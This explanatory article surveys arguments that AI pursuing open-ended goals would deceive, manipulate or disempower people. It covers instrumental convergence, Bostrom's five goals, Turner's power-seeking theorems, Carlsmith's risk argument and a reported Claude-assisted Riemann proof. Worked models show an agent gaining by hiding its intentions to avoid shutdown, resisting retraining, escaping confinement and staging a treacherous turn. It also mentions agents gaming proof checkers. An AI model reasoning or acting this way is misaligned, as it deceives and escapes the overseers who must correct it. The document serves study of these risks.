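# AI that manipulates people to pursue open-ended goals, in fiction and in theory

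## What an open-ended goal is

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI), and the scenarios researchers write to explain its risks, often share one plot. People give a machine a task. The machine works out that they would stop it if they knew how it meant to finish the task, so it hides its intentions and recruits some of them through flattery, payment or lies. By the time anyone understands what it is doing, nobody can switch it off, and it harms people who stand in its way or who merely live where it needs to build.

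Two ideas give a reason to take this plot seriously outside fiction. Bostrom (2012) named both in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophy paper on the motives of advanced AI. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. Much of the disagreement about these theses is over what their terms mean.

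### Agents, goals and deception

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. A chess program is an agent because it plays a move when it predicts that the move will lead to a better position. Saying that an agent "wants" a result means only that its choices steer towards that result, not that it has feelings. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. People with very different lives do this, rarely for pleasure, because it prevents trouble that would interfere with whatever else they want. His examples of final goals for machines are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever.

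Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computers and the freedom to keep running all contribute to that ability. Published versions of the convergence thesis differ in strength, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several of them. In some, the claim is only that certain instrumental goals are useful for most final goals. Bostrom also infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow illustrates the difference in *Instrumental Divergence* with the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help with all sorts of ends, but trying to get it can still make no sense given the time it takes and the chance of failure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also distinguishes a stronger claim, that agents would pursue these goals so far that success would permanently disempower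 humanity. Most people pursue money sometimes, but hardly any pursue it to that degree.

Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief because the belief serves the deceiver's goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a definition precise enough to apply to a program. One agent deceives another about a statement when it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. An agent intends the results that gave it sufficient reason to choose one course of action over another. A system that passes on its own mistake, as language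 models often do, therefore misleads people without deceiving them.

Manipulation means steering someone's choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, with or without false statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both coercion and rational persuasion, and its everyday examples include guilt trips, nagging, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). Philosophers disagree about what these have in common. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, while others treat it as trickery or as pressure. Bengio and colleagues require that the target lack full awareness or understanding of the influence, which fits gaslighting well but not nagging, since people notice when they are being nagged. The broader sense suits the plot better, because a machine can manipulate its guard by telling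 only truths chosen to win the guard's pity.

Confinement, or boxing, means keeping an AI where it can affect the world only through channels that people control. Bengio and colleagues use the term sandboxing for milder restrictions, such as limiting a system's internet access. A confined AI can still affect the world by influencing the people who control it, so discussions of confinement keep returning to manipulation. Loss of control means that AI systems are outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish an active form, in which systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow them. The plot concerns the active form. Its machine is misaligned, meaning it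 has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not want.

### How a bounded goal comes open

An open-ended goal has no point of completion, because achieving more is always better. The stock example is "Make as many paperclips as possible." "Make one hundred paperclips" is a bounded goal, because once the agent has made a hundred, more wire is of little or no use. A plot in which an AI manipulates people seems to need an open-ended goal, since only then does the AI always have a use for more machines and fewer interruptions.

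A target number limits a goal less than it seems to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI with human aims, explains why in its talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom's one job is to fill a cauldron. It scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and extra water earns nothing. The broom cannot choose outcomes directly, so it ranks actions by their expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If the cauldron is full with probability *p*, the expected score is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. The broom therefore maximises its expected score by making *p* as high as possible.

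Suppose *p*, the probability that the cauldron is full, is 99.9%, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket raises *p* to 99.99%, it adds only 0.0009 to the expected score, but standing idle adds nothing, so the broom fetches the bucket. Because *p* never reaches 1, the broom keeps fetching buckets and the workshop floods.

In Bostrom's version, an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can repeatedly test whether they meet the specification and keep acquiring resources for more tests, though each test is worth less than the last. Bostrom adds the condition that the agent continues only while no other action has a higher expected value. This condition matters because a person who has filled a kettle stops checking it to do other things, while an agent with a single goal has nothing else to do and can keep checking.

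In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares reserves the word "task" for a goal with limits on space, time, how far an agent can fulfil it, and the effort needed to do so. "Make one hundred paperclips" limits only the fulfilment, and even that limit fails if the agent keeps trying to become more certain that it has made one hundred. "Make one hundred paperclips by noon, and stop when you are 95% sure" is much closer to a task. A demand for speed helps in part. Gallow observes that an agent whose only goal is to bring a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its own purpose by stopping to hoard resources. Once the milk has arrived, though, the agent no longer has that reason to avoid hoarding, and a small doubt about whether it delivered the right thing could lead it to act again. The limits also have to apply to the system's parts. MIRI warns that a program with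 a bounded overall goal may contain parts that optimise something, such as memory use, without limit.

### What hiding is worth

A simple calculation shows how an open-ended goal can give an agent a reason to deceive. Suppose that an agent gains 1 unit of whatever it wants on each day it runs, for up to 1,000 days. If it reveals its intentions, its operator has a 50% chance of switching it off after day 10. Hiding them uses up 5 units and prevents the shutdown.

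| | Units if the operator would switch it off | Units if the operator would leave it on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 10 | 1,000 | 505 |
| Hiding | 995 | 995 | 995 |

Hiding yields 490 more units than candour, and it stays ahead even if the figures change a good deal. If the chance of shutdown is only 1%, hiding still leads by 995 units to 990.1. If there is a 40% chance that the operator sees through the pretence and switches the agent off after day 10, hiding yields 599 units, still more than candour's original 505. The length of the future the agent could lose matters more. If the 1,000 days are cut to 20, candour and hiding tie at 15 units each.

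An agent that needs only 5 units has them by the end of day 5, before any shutdown can come, so it gains nothing by hiding. The problem with the cauldron can recur, though, if the agent is unsure that it has them. Suppose that on day 10 it is 99.9% sure, and that recounting for the remaining 990 days would make it 99.99% sure. Candour then gives it an average certainty of 99.945%, while hiding gives it 99.99% and uses up 5 surplus units. Hiding is better again, but only by 0.045 percentage points. A one-in-a-thousand risk that an angry operator would confiscate the 5 units would be enough to make candour the better choice. For the open-ended agent, the same risk of losing everything would mean an expected loss of about 1 unit, against a gain of 490 from hiding.

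The calculation assumes that the agent foresees the shutdown, is able to deceive people and doesn't value honesty for its own sake. If lying lowered its score by more than 495 units, it would stay honest. The agent doesn't need to fear death to behave this way. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes this point about the brooms that multiply when Mickey Mouse tries to stop the original. Copies raise the probability of a full cauldron, so the broom has a reason to make them even without any urge to survive or reproduce. Simply rewarding the agent for being off doesn't help either, because if it expects a higher score from suspension than from work, it has a reason to trick people into pressing the button.

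An agent may behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong enough to succeed. This is usually called a treacherous turn. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine could do this by cooperating only as long as it expects cooperation to produce more digits than destroying humanity would.

### Side effects, obstacles and malice

The flooded workshop is harm as a side effect. The broom's score has no term for flooding, whereas MIRI's sketch of what the broom's owner cares about deducts 10 for a flood and a million for a death. The broom need not register that anyone is in the room. An agent that harms or deceives people to remove an obstacle has to represent them as able to interfere, and the harm or lie is a means to its goal. The 1,000-day agent deceives its operator only because the operator could interfere. Bostrom covers both possibilities in one footnote, writing that human beings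 might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources. A malicious agent wants people to suffer or die for its own satisfaction, or acts from something like hatred.

The orthogonality thesis allows for a malicious AI, since harm is as possible a final goal as any other, but the convergence thesis doesn't depend on malice. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's saying that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but has another use for your atoms. MIRI also dismisses the fear that machines will spontaneously develop a human hunger for power or rebel against their programming. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" follows its program throughout, but does so too effectively.

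These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. If a language model plays a vengeful computer because a user asked for a horror story, its output provides very little evidence about whether an agent with an ordinary task would remove a person who got in its way.

### Kinds of evidence

People who discuss how realistic the plot is draw on several kinds of evidence and often fail to distinguish them. Some argue informally that an agent would do something because it would be useful to the agent, but that inference may not hold. Theorems make the inference exact for agents that fit their assumptions, though the agents people build may not fit them. Novels and films show what people have found imaginable, and their plots can be compared with the arguments, but they are not observations of machines, because the author decides how the machine behaves. Scenarios by researchers have the same limitation,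 though a reader can check whether each step follows from the one before. In role-play experiments, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its guard, so the results may show only how well people resist other people.

Tests of language models do observe machines. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 recent studies, asking whether each one measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether its findings carry over to real use. They kept the theoretical arguments separate from this assessment, since weak experiments do not refute them. A last group of experiments concerns the effect of stories on models. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, including fiction, during pretraining, and later stages, called post-training, shape it into an assistant. The questions are whether anything a model picks up from stories about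 hostile machines survives post-training, and whether it changes what the model does on a real task.

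## The argument that different goals call for the same harmful steps

### Wishes granted too literally

The argument began with Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used fairy tales to explain how an obedient machine could ruin its owner. He was arguing against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, so they can always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed earlier games to adjust how much weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

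A machine's speed worried Wiener as much as its cleverness. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not find out what it is doing until it has finished. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he can't feel where his legs are. Even with a working off switch, people might not know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might pursue a win on points even if it meant the country's destruction, if the rules gave no points for the country's survival.

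Wiener saw the story of the enchanted broom that nearly drowns the sorcerer's apprentice as one of many tales in which magic carries out requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. He gets it from the factory where his son worked, as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. The wish came true exactly, and the father's mistake was to leave open how the money would come. Wiener's other example, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, doesn't really fit the pattern, since the genie acts out of malice rather than by taking a request literally.

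The broom and the factory don't deceive anyone. Wiener came closest to the story of a deceitful machine when he wrote about slavery. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined clever Greek philosophers, enslaved in Roman households, who ended up directing their masters. He didn't explain what a machine would gain from dominating its owner, but later writers did.

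### Machines that could use the whole Earth

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is usually credited with the first example. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report his suggestion that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain mathematical function equals zero, and it bears on how often prime numbers occur. The attribution to Minsky is a little uncertain, because *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, says only that the idea "possibly" comes from him.

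Wiener's factory makes too much of what its owner asked for, while Minsky's program takes supercomputers, which nobody asked it to do. The program takes them only because they are useful for the proof, and they would be just as useful for designing aircraft or forecasting the weather.

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer first appeared in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom chose an arbitrary goal to illustrate what he later named the orthogonality thesis. The machine's resistance to change also gave him some hope, because a superintelligence that began with a concern for people would have a reason to keep that concern.

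Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied the argument to a seemingly harmless machine, a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he argued that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because it can't win games while it is off and it plays better with more computing power. Omohundro expected advanced systems to improve themselves, act more rationally, protect their goals and themselves, avoid fooling themselves about how well they were doing, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which he thought designers could do.

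### Bostrom's five goals and their exceptions

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. His 2012 paper keeps the underlying idea but replaces drives with five goals that a wide range of agents would have reason to pursue. He notes exceptions to each goal, but people who repeat the list often leave them out.

The first of these steps is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. But software can copy itself or move to another machine, so it may not have reason to preserve any particular body or program, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

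For that reason Bostrom considers the second item, goal-content integrity, more fundamental than survival. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to keep the goal from changing. But an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others. For instance, it might come to value keeping its promises and let its partners inspect the change. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might drop part of a goal that uses a lot of memory and rarely affects its decisions.

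The third, cognitive enhancement, is useful because better reasoning leads to better choices. But an agent with reliable advisers may not need it, and thinking uses resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Intelligence becomes enormously valuable in the special case where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes.

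The fourth is better technology, which lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it wants. Whether a machine counts as better depends on whose goals it serves. Handloom weavers, for example, may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which threatened their trade.

The fifth goal is acquiring resources, which is where the pictures of planets turned into factories come from. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to expect a machine to stop wanting more early on, as people usually do at some point, even if it has no rivals to impress. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and a single self-replicating probe could start the colonisation of other star systems using very few resources. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to build defences for it or to compute better plans. The argument is much weaker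 for agents without such technology, which may find that expansion uses more resources than it brings in. It is also weaker for agents with equally powerful competitors. Bostrom says that the strategic considerations among such agents are not yet well understood.

So the full thesis is strongest for a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition and can expand using few resources. The chess robot, as a real household product, is far from meeting those conditions.

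### Would an agent protect its goal?

Developers correct AI systems largely by training them further. An agent that wanted to keep its goal would therefore have a reason to avoid correction, perhaps by pretending to have the goal its developers intended. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and faces a change that would make it enjoy burning them. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present standards, even though its future self would be delighted.

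Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They point out that the convergence thesis relies only on the kind of rationality that requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, not the kind that concerns choosing goals well. An agent that gives up a goal at noon may have done everything the goal required until then. After noon it no longer has the goal, so it cannot be failing to pursue it. The agent never neglects the means to a goal it holds, so they argue that giving up the goal is not irrational in this sense.

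The argument is convincing for an agent that simply drops a goal, but less so for one that can see the change coming. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and learns on Monday that its developers will retrain it on Tuesday. It expects 1,000 more paperclips if it lets them and a million more if it stops them. It makes this choice while it still wants paperclips, so allowing the retraining is by far the worse means to its current goal. An agent of the sort Omohundro describes, which compares the expected results of its actions, would try to stop the retraining whether or not failing to do so would be irrational. If Southan, Ward and Semler are still right, agents have one less reason to deceive the people who train them, but their reasons to survive and gather resources would remain.

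### From gathering resources to deceiving people

Bostrom's five goals do not include deception or harm to people. An agent could in principle pursue all five by buying computers with honestly earned money. To conclude that it would deceive or harm people, as in the fictional plot, one has to add premises about its situation and what else it values.

An agent has a reason to deceive people only if they can interfere with its plans and their beliefs affect whether they do. The agent must also understand this and expect the lie to last long enough to be worth telling. Lying is pointless if people would approve of the plan, and it doesn't work if they can read the agent's intentions directly. An agent too powerful to stop would have no need to lie either. Deception is therefore useful mainly to an agent that could gain from defying people but that they could still stop.

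Manipulation becomes useful to an agent when people control something it needs, such as a password, a laboratory or a signature, and when manipulating them is easier than paying or persuading them openly. The second condition isn't obviously met, because honest trade works well between people and avoids the risk that they will discover the manipulation and turn hostile.

An agent has a reason to escape from confinement if the resources it wants are outside, or if its operators are likely to shut it down. To escape, it needs other hardware to run on and a way to get there undetected. If a copy can pursue its goal, it can leave the original in place so that nothing appears to be missing.

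An agent may harm people if they threaten it or use resources that it wants. But it would do so only if harming them hindered its goal less than leaving them alone, and if nothing else it valued gave it a stronger reason not to. Bostrom allows that one might arrange things so that an agent served its own goal best by promoting human welfare, but it would have reason to do so only while that situation lasted.

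A small model puts these premises together. Let *G* be what the agent would gain, by its own standards, from getting people out of the way instead of continuing to cooperate. Let *C* be the weight it gives to the harm this would do them, *p* the probability that the attempt succeeds, and *L* what the agent loses if it fails. Assume for simplicity that a failed attempt hurts nobody. The agent then does better by attempting it when

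*p* × (*G* − *C*) > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Take *G* = 100, *C* = 40 and *L* = 20. With a 10% chance of success, the left side is 6 and the right side is 18, so the agent cooperates. With a 90% chance, the two sides are 54 and 2, so it attacks. It switches at 25%. The agent's values do not change, so a treacherous turn requires only a change in its strength. If people cannot interfere and have nothing that it wants, *G* is zero and the agent has no reason to attack, however strong it is. It also has no reason to attack if *C* is 100 or more.

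An open-ended goal is a problem here because it puts no upper limit on *G*. A paperclip maximizer might care about people, and consider their loss of control over the future as bad as the loss of a trillion paperclips. A paperclip weighs about a gram, so a trillion of them contain a million tonnes of steel, which is less than the world's steelworks produce in a day. If the agent expected to control the whole industry, it could expect to make enough paperclips within hours to outweigh its concern for people. Caring somewhat about people is not enough if that concern stays fixed while the value the agent can gain from its other goal grows without limit.

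### Minsky's problem, solved

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that, working with the company's AI model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the task in Minsky's example. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

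Alpöge describes a collaboration in a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work to a comparable situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe." *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats *Quanta Magazine*'s description of months of repeated work with an expert guiding the model. The proof did not require turning the Earth into supercomputers, but how much computing it took is unknown because Alpöge has not disclosed it (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026).

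This refutes one assumption that makes the example vivid, that the problem is so hard a machine would need far more computing than anybody would give it. It also counts against the crude reading that any AI able to prove the theorem would do something terrible when asked to, since somebody did ask and got a proof.

But Minsky's program has only one goal, the proof, and there is no sign that this is true of Claude. Alpöge chose the problem, steered the approach and decided when to publish. The proof shows what the system can do, but by the orthogonality thesis, that doesn't determine what its goals would be if it had its own. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence after about a day, and people went back to their other work. An agent with the proof as its only final goal might not have stopped there, because it could always have run one more check, like the agent that keeps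 testing its 32 paperclips.

An earlier failure is in some ways the better comparison, since Minsky's program starts seizing computers because the ones it has are not enough. Anthropic reports that an employee told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. It did not succeed, but it made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of the function's relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. One would hope an assistant would fail this way, but it is weak evidence about motives, because a system with no means of seizing computers would also have come back with whatever it had.

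Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people had begun to wonder whether AI agents asked for a proof might instead look for a bug in the checking software and exploit it. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, calls the concern theoretical and has not seen an agent do this unasked. His checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The concern is still a useful corrective to Minsky's picture of a machine that conquers the planet, because if a machine's goal is to satisfy a checker, the most efficient route may be a small fraud that needs no extra resources.

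Much of the alarm about the proof concerned ability. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, argues that mathematical skill has much in common with skill at AI research, so AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves rapidly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers both this view and the opposite one, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky and Häggström are right, the probability of success *p* in the model above could rise quickly. The proof provides no comparable evidence about *G* or *C*.

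### Three claims about power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad argues that discussions of convergence slide from the modest claim that power would help with many goals, to the stronger claim that many agents would pursue it, to the extreme claim that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Only the extreme claim supports the conclusion people fear.

Thorstad uses himself as an example of how the modest claim can be true while the next one is false. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he won't sacrifice these for a large gain. In terms of the model, his *C* is larger than his *G*. Agents usually have several goals, and an argument that considers only one at a time leaves out conflicts with the others.

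Joe Carlsmith makes the best-known argument for the extreme conclusion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and in a shorter version from 2025. The argument has six premises about what will have happened by 2070. In the original report, Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that are powerful and can plan | 65% |
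| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements, useful mainly for showing where disagreement matters. Someone who gives the fourth premise a probability of 6.5% but accepts the other probabilities ends up at 0.5%.

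Convergence supports two of the premises. It is Carlsmith's reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power, and it helps explain why aligned ones may be hard to build, since it is difficult to find useful goals that power would not serve. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. An agent would cause a catastrophe only if it gave far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or valued something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm. These correspond to a *C* that is too small and a *G* that is too large, and Thorstad asks why anyone should expect either.

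He considers several answers. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In Stuart Russell's example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more medical trials. In a real case on a smaller scale, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such flaws may be hard to detect, since modern systems are difficult to interpret and a misaligned one might conceal its goals.

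Thorstad accepts all of this but denies that such problems would grow into a catastrophe. He argues that the agents in these examples were very simple, whereas a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge understands what people mean by an instruction and has seen enough different situations to be less likely to fixate on keys. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

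Thorstad has a point about how machines now receive instructions. The cancer story, like "The Monkey's Paw", depends on a servant that understands the words of a wish but not its purpose, and language models are not much like that. The GPT-4o exchange is weaker evidence. Thorstad observes, while discussing hidden goals, that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing the plan, so a sincere model and a deceptive one would both have answered no. And if the orthogonality thesis is right, a system can understand morality without being moved by it, much as a con artist understands what the victim would consider a betrayal.

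In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that indifference to people is enough to make an AI dangerous, without any dramatic failure of values. Training selects a system for its behaviour, and in their view the resulting preferences need not resemble what the trainers intended. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, yet people invented sucralose, a sweetener with practically no energy in it. A superintelligence with similarly odd preferences would have other uses for the planet, and it might have reason to prevent people from building a rival.

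When the agent is indifferent, *C* is zero and its choice depends heavily on its power. If it would gain only 1 unit by removing people and would lose 20 by failing, it needs a chance of success above about 95%. Indifference would therefore give an AI system of ordinary ability very little reason for war. But a trivial gain would be reason enough for a superintelligence that could hardly fail, which is the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about.

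Even there, a small amount of the right kind of concern for people could be enough to make an agent leave the Earth alone. An agent with access to other star systems would give up only a tiny part of what it could have by doing so, so a *C* of 2 would already outweigh a *G* of 1. The disagreement is about whether training is likely to produce that concern in a form that survives a great increase in power. Thorstad sees it in the moral understanding that language models already have, while Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as a narrow target that current methods cannot reliably hit.

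Carlsmith's fourth premise is weaker than Thorstad's extreme claim in one respect. The premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, not that a wide range of agents would, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. But when people don't know which systems will be built, they usually expect some to be dangerous because they think agents in general tend to seek power. Thorstad finds that claim unproven. Several researchers have tried to prove it mathematically.

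## Theorems about power-seeking

The claim that power is useful for "most" goals requires a way of counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives one, defines goals and power exactly, and proves what agents that always choose perfectly would tend to do. Other researchers have since extended these results, started from different assumptions, or denied that they have much bearing on the machines people will build.

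### Power as an average

The model is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does). It has a finite number of states, each a complete description of the agent's situation, and a finite number of actions. Actions move the agent between states, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. In this model, an agent's final goal is its reward function.

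Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

To measure the power of a state, Turner and colleagues consider many possible reward functions, work out the best total the agent could collect under each one if it started from that state, and average the results. With two adjustments, the formula is

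POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state, *R* is a reward function, and *R*(*s*) is the reward it gives to *s*. *V*(*s*, γ) is the discounted total reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it follows the optimal policy for *R*. E is the average over all the reward functions being considered. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ) / γ converts the total into a reward per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

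Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is off stays off, so it collects *R*(*s*) at every step, for a total of *R*(*s*) / (1 − γ). After both adjustments this comes to *R*(*s*), which averages 1/2, so the machine has some power even though it has no choices. A machine in a room with two positions can stay where it is or move to the other one. From the next step on, it can occupy whichever position has the higher reward, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. The machine therefore has more power in the room than when it is off.

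The definition measures an agent's power by what its best policy would achieve, even if the agent has no way to find that policy. Turner and colleagues note the odd result that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket wins. They offer a variant for limited agents that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

### Counting by shuffling

The average depends on which reward functions go into it. If they all reward only being off, off is the most powerful state. To avoid choosing between reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any one, keep its list of numbers, and reassign those numbers to the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever list one starts with, at least as many of these shuffles support it as oppose it. This is a weak sense of "most" because a tie is enough, though they also give conditions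 that rule out a tie in every case.

One of the two main theorems compares states. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with only the labels changed, then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. The other theorem compares actions. Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the environment, which the agent cannot reach in any other way, and one part contains a relabelled copy of the other. For most reward functions, entering the larger part is then at least as good as entering the smaller one.

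Both theorems hold at any discount rate, but few environments contain such exact copies. A related result applies to more environments, but only for agents whose only goal is a high average reward in the long run. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state, so they tend to avoid shutdown altogether, since they could never leave it.

In a small example, shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the best outcome requires staying on in the other 18. Only the order of the rewards matters, not their sizes. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the share favouring it would rise from three-quarters to 99%. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of final arrangements, so most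 reward functions favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

The agent loses no reward by staying on in this example. Suppose instead that the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that resisting shutdown reduces the agent's reward by 1.5. Resisting is then better only if the reward for being off is 1 or 2, which is true in 12 of the 24 cases. If the reduction is 2.5, resisting is better in only 6. A machine that has to fight its operators to stay on faces this kind of loss, so the share of goals for which resisting is better depends on how hard the fight would be.

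Seeking power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is not always optimal. They construct an environment in which one state gives access to three final outcomes and has a power of 3/4, while another gives access to only two of them and has a power of 2/3. For two-thirds of random reward functions, the agent does better to go straight to the less powerful state, because the highest-reward outcome can be reached from there and going through the more powerful state would take longer.

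The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) assume that an agent behaves optimally and can observe everything that matters. In most real tasks agents can't observe that much, and trained systems rarely behave optimally. Turner et al. conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering anyone else. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax the assumption of optimality. They show that similar tendencies appear in many kinds of decision-maker, including ones that learn from experience, as long as changing the goal can redirect the behaviour.

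### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that a designer could use the counting argument to make most agents leave the world. The designer would replace the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and nothing it does there affects anyone. If Dreamland has six outcomes and staying in the world still has three, the best of the nine is in Dreamland two times out of three. By the same reasoning that led most agents to avoid shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland.

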